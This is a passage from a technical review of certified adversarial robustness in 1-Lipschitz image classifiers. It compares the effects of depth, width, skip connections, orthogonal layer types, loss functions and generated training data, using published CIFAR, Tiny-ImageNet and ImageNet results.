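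The comparison between plain and linear residual networks does not isolate the effect of the skip connection, because the linear residual block also multiplies its branch by $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, and by a learned factor for each channel. With 18 blocks, the factor $1/\sqrt L$ reduces the branch's output to about a quarter of its unscaled size. As explained earlier, one can merge a linear residual block into a single convolution with the same output and the same bound, so the difference between the networks must come from training.

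The plain network's failure at 18 blocks is also weak evidence about orthogonal layers, because that network was not orthogonal. GloRo training does not keep a layer's smaller singular values from shrinking, so gradients can vanish in a way that orthogonal layers prevent. Plain SOC and BCOP networks lose accuracy with depth but still train at 40 layers.

Hu and colleagues also plot the certified accuracy of their networks on CIFAR-100 against depth, next to that of BCOP, SOC and Cayley networks. For the orthogonal networks they used the best published results, which come from different architectures and training recipes, so the plot compares whole systems and does not isolate the effect of a skip connection.

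Two further experiments support the linear block. The first compared plain and linear residual blocks in 12-block networks, using both EMMA and an older GloRo loss. On CIFAR-10, the linear residual blocks added more than seven points of certified accuracy under either loss, while switching from the older loss to EMMA added less than half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, the linear residual blocks added two to three points and EMMA added about one.

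The second experiment used transformer-like networks that replace attention with a fixed, learned mixing of image positions. Changing their ordinary residual feed-forward blocks to linear ones raised certified accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100. The benefit is therefore not specific to convolutional networks, although both variants had lower certified accuracy than the convolutional networks.

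### Depth and width in linear residual networks

Hu and colleagues extended the linear residual networks to 36 blocks, keeping 256 channels. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 30.3 |
| 18 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 30.6 |
| 24 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| 30 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
| 36 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.4 |

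On CIFAR-10, accuracy levels off at 66.9%. Using six times as many blocks as the shallowest network raises it by 1.4 points, and more than half of that gain comes from the first doubling. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy falls from 30.7% at 24 blocks to 30.4% at 36. This drop is too small to interpret, since the score for the same 12-block configuration also differs by 0.3 points between this table (30.3%) and the width comparison (30.0%).

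In the width comparison, all networks have 12 blocks.

| Dataset | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.6 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that width improves accuracy more steadily than depth. Accuracy is still rising at 512 channels, but doubling the channels quadruples the weights in each convolution. On CIFAR-10, 12 blocks of 512 channels and 30 blocks of 256 channels both reach 66.9% accuracy. With 3-by-3 kernels, the wide network has about 28 million weights in its blocks and the deep one about 18 million. Up to this point, adding depth uses weights at least as efficiently as adding width.

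Both effects are much smaller than the effect of more data. Hu and colleagues trained an image generator on each training set and used it to produce a million additional images. Adding these images raised the network with 12 blocks and 512 channels from 66.9% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10, from 38.3% to 41.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 30.6% to 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

For ImageNet, they again used 12 blocks, this time with 588 channels, and reached a certified accuracy of 35.0%. The number of classes made this dataset especially hard. In a separate test at a radius of 1, going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 lowered an ordinarily trained network's accuracy by about 10%, while the certified network's clean and certified accuracy both fell by about 30%.

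### Convex potential and SLL networks

Convex potential and SLL networks always have skip connections, so they cannot be used to test the effect of removing those connections. Their results still help answer whether residual networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 gain from depth. Araujo and colleagues trained SLL networks in the same four sizes as the convex potential networks. The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, at a radius of 36/255, with the corrected figures for SLL.

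| | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 20 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Channels | 45 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Dense layers | 7 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Convex potential, CIFAR-10 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 63.9 | 64.4 |
| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| Convex potential, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| SLL, CIFAR-100 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 36.7 |

Accuracy rises with every step, and the networks with 90 or 120 convolutional layers show no collapse like that of plain BCOP networks. But no step changes depth alone. The step from medium to large comes closest, since it triples the number of convolutional layers at a constant 60 channels, but it also adds five dense layers and widens the dense layers. This step raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.5 or 0.6 points, and the dense layers could account for all of the gain. With 3-by-3 kernels, the 90 convolutions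 of the large network hold about 3 million of its 118 million weights.

The test of convex potential networks with up to 1,000 layers, mentioned earlier, is better controlled because it varied only the number of convolutional layers and kept 30 channels throughout. The greatest depths did not improve clean accuracy, the only outcome measured.

Hu and colleagues found an error in the original SLL code, so the figures had to be corrected. The code added a tiny constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This made some steps slightly too long, so the layers were not exactly 1-Lipschitz. After the correction, the extra-large network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 65.8% to 64.8%, and the gain from the smallest network to the largest shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0.

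The effect was much greater at a radius of 1. The original figures rose with size from 20.4% to 27.3%, but the corrected figures rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, so most of the apparent benefit of size at that radius came from invalid certificates. Depth experiments are particularly vulnerable to this problem because small violations of the Lipschitz bound can multiply from layer to layer and make the deepest network look best.

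### SOC and BCOP in standard residual networks

Singla and Feizi put their SOC layer and BCOP into standard residual networks and trained them in the usual way, without certificates. The table shows clean accuracy in percent. BCOP ran out of memory in the 50-layer network.

| Network | Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | SOC, CIFAR-10 | BCOP, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | SOC, CIFAR-100 | BCOP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
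| ResNet-18 | 95.10 | 94.24 | 92.38 | 77.60 | 74.55 | 71.16 |
| ResNet-34 | 95.54 | 94.44 | 93.79 | 78.60 | 75.52 | 73.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.47 | 94.68 | – | 78.11 | 77.95 | – |

The gap between SOC and BCOP on CIFAR-10 is 1.9 points in ResNet-18 and 0.7 in ResNet-34. In plain networks, the gap in clean accuracy is 6.6 points at 20 layers and 10.7 at 35. Singla and Feizi conjecture that skip connections narrow the gap by letting the gradient flow relatively freely, without having to pass through the convolutions.

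Part of the narrowing is an effect of scale, because networks that are all above 92% accuracy cannot differ by much. Error rates give a fairer comparison. BCOP makes 28% more errors than SOC in the plain 20-layer network and 32% more in ResNet-18, so the gap does not narrow at this depth. It narrows in the deeper networks, from 40% more errors in the plain 35-layer network to 12% more in ResNet-34.

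BCOP is the layer that suffers most from depth in plain networks, where its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 6.8 points between 20 and 35 layers. With skip connections, its accuracy instead rises by 1.4 points from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34.

This does not establish that easier gradient flow is the reason. Both layers in the plain networks already preserve the gradient's length, so any advantage would have to come from its direction or from how it reaches the parameters. Standard residual networks also use batch normalization and unscaled skip connections, so their Lipschitz constants can exceed 1, which may itself make depth easier to use.

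Singla and Feizi also trained ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and attacked it with changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 43.73% accuracy with SOC, close to the 44.39% with ordinary convolutions, but only 34.85% with BCOP.

### Evidence against skip connections

Hu and colleagues write that several papers had found residual networks to have lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than plain ones, but the papers they cite, which introduced SOC and the Cayley layer, offer little support. In the SOC paper, Singla and Feizi report only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for residual networks. The main results for the Cayley layer likewise give certified accuracy for a plain network and accuracy under attack for the residual ones. Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for the claim, since ordinary residual blocks did worse than plain ones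 at 6 blocks.

A skip connection with a valid Lipschitz bound of 1 does not guarantee high certified accuracy either. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their design with 12 blocks and 512 channels, certified accuracy was 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.9% and 38.3% for linear residual blocks. They conclude that the largest SLL networks are accurate mainly because they have 236 million parameters.

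Size cannot be the whole explanation, however. The smallest SLL network has 41 million parameters, fewer than the 49 million in Hu and colleagues' linear residual network, and reaches 62.8% on CIFAR-10 in its own architecture. SLL layers may depend on the dense layers or training recipe that Araujo and colleagues used with them. The result still shows that the type of residual block can matter more than whether the network has one.

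Residual designs can introduce numerical problems. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), which derives Lipschitz-bounded layers from a matrix factorization, warns that its residual version is unstable in deep networks unless the software updates the factorization more robustly.

The 20-layer test by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest match to the question about orthogonal networks. It kept the layers orthogonal and measured certified accuracy. A skip connection helped LOT but left SOC practically unchanged. By contrast, Su and colleagues gained 17 points under attack at 22 layers. The benefit seems to depend on how well the plain network already trains, but Xu and colleagues did not test SOC both with and without a skip connection at 30 or 40 layers, where its accuracy falls.

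That experiment would now be easy to set up because the library by Boissin and colleagues includes wrappers that add a 1-Lipschitz skip connection around any orthogonal convolution and its activation. One could train the same SOC or BCOP network with and without the wrapper at 10 to 40 layers, tune the learning rate separately for each depth, and compare certified accuracy.

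## Limits that remain when gradients are preserved: expressiveness, loss and data

A 1-Lipschitz network computes a 1-Lipschitz function at any depth, so adding layers can bring it closer to the best function in that class but cannot take it outside the class. If a 10-layer network is already close to the best 1-Lipschitz classifier that can be learned from the training images, another 30 layers can improve it very little, even with perfectly preserved gradients.

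Depth also stops helping in networks that show no sign of training trouble. Lai and colleagues trained LipConvnets with BRO layers at four depths and three widths. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent, by number of channels in the first stage.

| Layers | CIFAR-100, 32 channels | CIFAR-100, 48 | CIFAR-100, 64 | Tiny-ImageNet, 32 channels | Tiny-ImageNet, 48 | Tiny-ImageNet, 64 |
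|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.06 | 35.80 | 36.21 | 27.47 | 27.79 | 28.26 |
| 10 | 35.36 | 36.19 | 36.70 | 28.06 | 28.12 | 28.36 |
| 15 | 35.51 | 36.50 | 36.57 | 27.66 | 27.96 | 28.73 |
| 20 | 35.68 | 36.09 | 36.47 | 27.23 | 27.88 | 28.03 |

No column varies by more than 0.9 points, which is close to the sampling error. Doubling the width adds 0.8 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

Four different limits could produce such a plateau, and they predict different things about certified accuracy on the training images.

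| Limit | Certified accuracy on training images | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Low, but higher in deeper or wider networks | A larger network |
| Optimization | Low, and lower in deeper networks | Longer or better-tuned training |
| Loss function | Changes with the settings of the loss at any depth | A different temperature or target margin |
| Data | High, with a large gap to the test images | More training images |

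Several limits can apply at once, and the one that matters most may change with depth.

### Which classifiers a 1-Lipschitz function can represent

A 1-Lipschitz function cannot rise steeply, but it can draw the same boundaries between classes as an ordinary network. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Dividing the logits of any network with Lipschitz constant $L$ by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions, because the division does not change which logit is highest. However, the margins shrink by a factor of $L$. With $L=1{,}000$, a margin of 10 becomes 0.01 and certifies a radius of about 0.007.

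They also prove a stronger result for two classes. If each class occupies a closed region of a bounded input space, some 1-Lipschitz function has the correct sign at every input and a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. The smallest change that moves an input to the boundary has exactly that length, so no certificate for the same boundary could be larger. The assumption implies a gap between the classes, since two closed, bounded regions that do not overlap cannot touch. An appendix extends the result to more than two classes.

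This theorem is about functions, and a network still has to approximate the function. For that step, Béthune and colleagues rely on a universality theorem from Anil's group, which assumes a different norm constraint. Béthune and colleagues use orthogonal matrices in their experiments, and they note that no universality proof covered such networks at the time. Goujon's later theorem does not cover them either.

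An experiment with random labels tests expressiveness more directly. Random labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. Béthune and colleagues replaced all the labels in CIFAR-100 with random ones and trained a network with two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a normalized output layer, about 4.3 million weights in all. With cross-entropy, the network matched the random labels on 99.9% of the training images, 38.2% of them robustly at 36/255. With a loss that directly rewards a margin, the shares were 99.8% and 91%. Accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing.

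Three layers were therefore enough to fit 50,000 images robustly at the usual radius, even with meaningless labels. The same network reached only 19% at a radius of 72/255. This may mean that expressiveness matters more at larger radii, but the loss had a target margin of only 36/255, which could also explain the low result.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, among others, have argued that robust classification requires larger models, as Prach and Lampert (2024) report in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. The random-label result is compatible with this argument because fitting a particular training set can take far fewer parameters than classifying all natural images robustly.

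### Certificates that are smaller than the true distance

A network can also have the right boundary but give certificates that are too small. Networks with MaxMin are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function in each. The signed distance to the boundary is often not piecewise linear, even when the boundary is made of straight lines.

Suppose one class fills the quarter-plane where $x\le0$ and $y\le0$. The function $\max(x,y)$ describes this boundary exactly, is 1-Lipschitz and has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere. At the point $(1,1)$ it equals 1, so it certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest point of the quarter-plane is the corner, $\sqrt2$ away. The certified radius is therefore only 71% of the true distance. With ten coordinates instead of two, it would be $1/\sqrt{10}$ of the true distance, or 32%.

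More linear pieces reduce the error. The function

$$\max\left(x,\;y,\;\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

has the same boundary and is exact at $(1,1)$, and in the worst direction it still covers 92% of the distance. In high dimensions, however, a corner faces a vast range of directions, and covering them all this closely can require a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the dimension. A piecewise linear network may thus need extra capacity for tight certificates, beyond what it needs to draw the boundary. Extra depth could supply it, since each layer can multiply the number of pieces.

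The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack limits how much this can matter. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on one of their larger CIFAR-10 networks, which had a clean accuracy of 81.1%.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 |

True robustness lies between the two columns, so perfectly tight certificates would raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 6.2 points at 36/255 and 22.2 points at 108/255. At the usual radius, most of the shortfall from 100% comes from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

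### Cross-entropy when the logits are bounded

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot reduce its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, as an unconstrained network can, so the scale of the logits in the loss becomes an important setting. Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a number $\tau$ before computing the loss. They call $\tau$ the temperature, although most papers use that word for a number that divides the logits. Raising $\tau$ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant.

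A 10-class example shows why the common default of $\tau=1$ suits these networks badly. To certify a radius of 36/255, an image needs a margin of about 0.2. If the nine wrong classes are tied, the probability that cross-entropy assigns to the correct class is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+9e^{-0.2\,\tau}} .$$

At $\tau=1$ this probability is 12%, barely above the 10% for guessing. The loss on a correct and certified image is then almost as high as for a guess, so training keeps trying to increase the image's margin. At $\tau=16$ the probability is 73%, so more of the gradient comes from images that the network still gets wrong.

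As $\tau$ approaches zero, minimizing cross-entropy becomes equivalent to maximizing the average margin, where misclassified images have negative margins. But Béthune and colleagues construct pairs of non-overlapping classes for which every function that maximizes the average margin misclassifies almost half of the examples.

They measured the effect with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. These networks are 1-Lipschitz, but their convolutions are not exactly orthogonal. The table gives accuracy in percent.

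| $\tau$ | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Under PGD at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 |

The best value of $\tau$ depends on the radius, and the differences between values of $\tau$ are larger than most of the effects of depth described earlier. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD shrinks from 22 points at $\tau=8$ to 2.5 at $\tau=0.25$. The looseness of the certificates therefore depends strongly on the loss and is not fixed by piecewise linearity.

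The same experiment shows that a loss can cause underfitting. Training on all of the images instead of half raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points at $\tau=8$ but by only 0.1 points at $\tau=0.5$, where the loss limited accuracy.

Prach and Lampert obtained a larger effect with a single architecture by adding a parameter to the loss that controls how strongly it normalizes the logits. Between two settings of this parameter, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.8% while certified accuracy rose from 0% to 61.7%. The 1-Lipschitz architecture can thus generalize about as well as an ordinary convolutional network when the loss does not encourage robustness.

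Béthune and colleagues prove that when a 1-Lipschitz function minimizes cross-entropy, its bounded logits keep the norm of the loss gradient for each training image above a fixed positive value. The effects of these gradients on the parameters still cancel when averaged over all the images. Training can therefore stall even though every layer passes back a sizeable gradient without shrinking it.

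### The capacity argument for logit annealing

Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training image a large margin, so the loss should spread the available margin more evenly. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely, on average, the functions in a class can match random signs assigned to each of the $n$ training images.

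Their theorem uses a loss that equals 1 for misclassified images and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average training loss $\hat R$ satisfies

$$\hat R\;\ge\;P_e-2\mathfrak R-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $P_e$ is the probability of misclassifying a new image and $\mathfrak R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the loss. They also show that $\mathfrak R$ is at most $L/\rho$ times the average length of the input vectors. A small Lipschitz constant would then mean low complexity, and low complexity would keep the training loss from falling far below the error rate.

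This argument is weaker than it looks because the inequality is a rearranged generalization bound. It implies that training and test performance must be similar when complexity is low, but not that either must be poor. The bound on $\mathfrak R$ is also too loose to show that complexity is low. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after the mean is subtracted, so the bound is 70 with $L=1$ and $\rho=0.2$, although the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The right-hand side is then negative, and the inequality holds for any network. The random-label experiment, which measures something close to Rademacher complexity, showed ample capacity at 36/255.

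Lai and colleagues also observed that no training image reached a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the reward for large margins. They attribute this to limited capacity, but the distances between images also limit the margins. If two images from different classes are a distance $D$ apart, their certified radii cannot sum to more than $D$, however large the network is.

The resulting loss, called logit annealing, is

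$$\mathcal L=-T\,(1-p_t)^\beta\log p_t,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z-\xi y}{T}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and $p_t$ is the probability of the correct class. The offset $\xi$ lowers the correct logit during training, so that it has to exceed the others by a wider margin. The temperature $T$ sets the scale. Both come from the earlier loss in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022). The new factor $(1-p_t)^\beta$ reduces the weight of images that already have a large margin. With two classes and the default settings ($T=0.75$, $\xi=2$, $\beta=5$), this factor falls from 0.65 at a margin of 0.2 to 0.03 at a margin of 2.

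In a 10-layer BRO network, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 62.1% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10, from 34.1% to 35.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 26.3% to 28.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. This comparison changes the offset, the temperature and the annealing together. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% as the annealing parameter $\beta$ varied from 1 to 7, so the offset and temperature may account for most of the gain.

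A better loss does not make depth useful either. The BRO networks in this section's first table used the logit annealing loss, and their accuracy still barely changed from 5 to 20 layers.

### How much data robust classification needs

People recognize objects despite small disturbances, so accurate and robust classifiers exist for ordinary photographs. Prach and Lampert prove that learning such a classifier from examples can be far harder than learning one that is only accurate.

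Their proof uses artificial data with $d$ coordinates. The first $d-1$ are each +1 or −1 at random, and an unknown rule $\phi$ assigns one of two labels to every combination. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number $\delta$. An ordinary classifier can label every example correctly using only the sign of the last coordinate. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of size $\delta$, so a robust classifier has to learn $\phi$ from the others. If $\phi$ can be any rule, the training examples give no information about the labels of combinations outside the training set.

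For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the remaining combinations, no method does better than guessing on average, so average robust accuracy stays below 51% even though a perfectly robust classifier, $\phi$, exists.

The theorem depends on the rule being completely arbitrary, and natural images have far more structure. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) finds a milder gap for normally distributed data. According to Prach and Lampert's summary, one example can be enough for an accurate classifier in that setting, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. The result applies to input changes limited in each coordinate rather than in Euclidean length.

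Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 resembles their construction by splitting the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in image space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz convex potential network on the result. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy at 36/255.

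| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them. The 1-Lipschitz network cannot use them robustly even on its training images. It can fit the first 16 components robustly, but what it learns from them carries over poorly to new images. CIFAR-10 therefore resembles the artificial data in that part of the information ordinary networks use is too faint for a robust classifier.

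Prach and Lampert also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, while more computation on the same images helped much less. If that rate continued, going from 62% to 90% would take about 2.4 million images. The rate is unlikely to hold that far, because gains have to shrink as accuracy nears 100%. With generated images, the gains also eventually slowed when the network stayed the same size.

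Convolutional and fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks performed about equally well after long training, whereas convolutions are a great advantage in ordinary image classification. This suggests that convolutional structure does little to help find robust features, which may be one reason why more convolutions add so little.

Béthune and colleagues are more optimistic about generalization. They bound the number of examples needed to learn a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a fixed margin. Because the bound does not depend on the architecture, they conclude that a network with an appropriate margin can be arbitrarily large without risk of overfitting. But the bound grows exponentially with the input dimension. For 3,072 pixel values and a margin of 0.1, it far exceeds the size of any possible dataset, so it does not rule out overfitting with 50,000 images. Their own random-label network overfits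 to an extreme degree, with 99.8% accuracy on the training images and 1% on new ones.

### Underfitting and overfitting

The network in the last row of the table above certified 93% of its training images but only 62% of the test images, which is direct evidence of overfitting. Separately, Prach and Lampert removed data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, and raised the offset in the loss to $\sqrt2$. A fully connected network of almost-orthogonal layers then reached nearly perfect certified accuracy on the training set at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius, but its accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. Because these networks fit their training images so well, neither expressiveness nor optimization can be their main limit.

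Training time may reconcile this result with the same researchers' earlier remark that 1-Lipschitz networks have more trouble fitting than generalizing. The overfitted networks were trained for 3,000 passes through the data, while those in the LipConvnet depth sweeps were trained for 200. Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to require many passes. A network that can fit the data after 3,000 passes may still underfit after 200, and a deeper one may need longer.

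These results also do not include certified training accuracy at each depth, the test proposed at the start of this section. Prach and Lampert used layers that are 1-Lipschitz but not exactly orthogonal, and they did not vary the depth. The LipConvnet sweeps varied the depth, but their published results include only test accuracy.

Expressiveness theorems cannot fill this gap because they describe the best available weights, not those that training finds. For example, the 40-layer BCOP network could in principle copy the 10-layer one, yet training finds weights that perform far worse.

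The indirect evidence suggests different limits at different depths. Optimization is the more likely cause of the collapse of BCOP and Cayley networks, since SOC networks of the same depth and width, trained on the same images, do much better. The flat results for BRO networks between 5 and 20 layers look more like a data limit. Their accuracy doesn't fall with depth, as it would if optimization were failing, or clearly rise, as it would if the shallow networks lacked expressiveness. The best plain SOC networks and the overfitted network of Prach and Lampert also reach the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 62%, although their layers, losses and training times differ.

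## Large certified models: what depth, width and data each contribute

If data is the main limit once optimization works, a larger network should help more when it is trained on more images. The strongest certified networks published since 2024 allow a rough test of this, because their designers changed size, data, loss and layer type, often one at a time, and reported what each change added.

### Dense layers and generated images

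In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) started from LiResNet, the linear residual network described earlier, with 12 convolutional blocks of 512 channels. Stacking more than about a dozen of these blocks had brought little improvement, and the network could not overfit CIFAR-10, so they looked for other ways to add capacity. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent, as they added each change. All rows use generated images.

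| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with 12 blocks | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Add 8 dense layers before the classifier | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Orthogonalize the layers that follow the convolutions | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| Make the 8 dense layers orthogonal too | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Use better generated images, and more of them per batch | 78.1 | 50.1 |

The dense layers have 2,048 units each and hold about 34 million of the final network's 83 million weights. Here too, adding depth soon helps little, since going from 8 to 16 dense layers added only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

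Hu and colleagues make a dense layer orthogonal by taking a square matrix $V$, factoring $VV^T=LL^T$ with $L$ lower triangular (the Cholesky decomposition), and using $W=L^{-1}V$. Then $WW^T=L^{-1}LL^TL^{-T}=I$, so the layer preserves every gradient's norm. They apply this to $I+V$ instead of $V$, so a layer with a small $V$ can start near the identity without a skip connection. In the final network, ordinary dense layers with only a penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 77.0% on CIFAR-10, so orthogonality in these layers adds about one point.

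Generated images matter far more. Without them, the final design reached 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100, and adding them raised these scores by 8.9 and 11.1 points. They also made the new layers more useful. The dense and orthogonal layers improved on the original LiResNet's 66.9% and 38.3% by 2.3 and 0.7 points without generated images, but by 5.6 and 5.0 points when both designs used them. These figures come from two papers with slightly different training settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Extra capacity seems to help mainly when there are more images to fit.

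It is less obvious why the generated images help at all, since the generator learned from the same training set. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on outliers and images close to a class boundary. Two results fit this view. Networks learned generated images faster than real ones, and training on generated images alone gave 75.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.2% for real images alone. The best mixture had three generated images for every real one. But the results would fit equally well if generated images filled gaps between the real ones and so reduced overfitting.

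Image selection also brings in some outside information. Hu's group scored the generated images with a classifier that others had pretrained on 940 million photographs, then discarded the lowest-scoring fifth. This step added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

### BRO layers in the same design

Lai and colleagues replaced the convolutions in this design with their BRO layers and called the result BRONet. The version for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 has 12 BRO convolutions with 512 channels, eight dense layers and 68 million parameters. All its convolutions are orthogonal except the first, because a looser constraint helped there.

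BRONet has no ordinary skip connections, but it follows LiResNet in adding a fixed identity kernel to each layer's unconstrained parameter $V$. If the learned part is small, the layer $I-2V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T$ reverses the sign of half the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, because $V$ has half as many columns as rows. The network therefore starts without mixing channels or positions, much like a network that starts at the identity.

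Trained without generated images, BRONet reached a certified accuracy at 36/255 of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.2% on CIFAR-100. LiResNet with dense layers reached 69.8% and 40.2% when Lai's group retrained it. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where BRONet reached 37.6% and LiResNet 35.3%. Logit annealing, the loss described in the previous section, accounts for 1.2 of those 2.3 points, and the BRO layers and a new pooling step together account for the other 1.1.

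Lai and colleagues also compared types of convolution using the same overall design, loss and generated images. Several of the orthogonal layers need so much memory that the networks could have only two or six of them. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

| Convolution | Convolutional layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 76.4 | 47.6 |
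| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 77.7 | 48.7 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 76.6 | 47.4 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 76.8 | 47.6 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 78.2 | 48.9 |
| Ordinary, with a Lipschitz penalty | 12 | 83M | 78.1 | 48.9 |
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 78.3 | 49.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the network with two LOT convolutions is 1.9 points behind the one with twelve BRO convolutions. The three best layer types are within 0.2 points of each other, even though one is not orthogonal. Because the comparison changes depth and layer type together, it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a layer. The small gaps do suggest that, with the same data and loss, neither depth nor layer type makes much difference in this design. The eight dense layers may be part of the reason, since they make even the two-convolution network fairly deep.

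Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10, 8.9 on CIFAR-100 and 3.1 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Lai's group used 4 million generated images, 80 times the size of the training set. Prach and Lampert measured a gain of 5 points each time the number of real images doubled. At that rate, about 95,000 additional photographs would give the same 7.7-point gain, so a generated image helps only a small fraction as much as a real one.

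More computation may explain part of the gain. On the two CIFAR datasets, each training step used 256 real images, and the runs with generated data added another 768, so those networks processed four times as many images in the same number of steps. Extra computation is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because it did little on its own for Prach and Lampert's networks.

### Orthogonal layers in standard architectures

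BRO, Cayley and LOT layers all work in the frequency domain, where the cost of computing the orthogonal weights grows with the number of pixels. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* avoids this by building the kernel directly. Like BCOP, it composes smaller orthogonal convolutions. The result is orthogonal if all of them have orthonormal rows, or all have orthonormal columns. Merging a convolution with kernel width $k_A$ and one with kernel width $k_B$ takes a number of multiplications proportional to

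$$c_o\,c_i\,c_{\text{int}}\,\big[(k_A+k_B-1)\,k_B\big]^2 ,$$

where $c_i$, $c_{\text{int}}$ and $c_o$ are the numbers of input, intermediate and output channels. Image size does not appear, which makes the method attractive for high-resolution images.

The networks in that paper certify 26.3% of ImageNet images at 36/255, compared with BRONet's 37.6%. The architecture, loss and training also differ, so the gap does not show that the layer is worse. The construction's main benefit is making orthogonal versions of standard architectures computationally practical.

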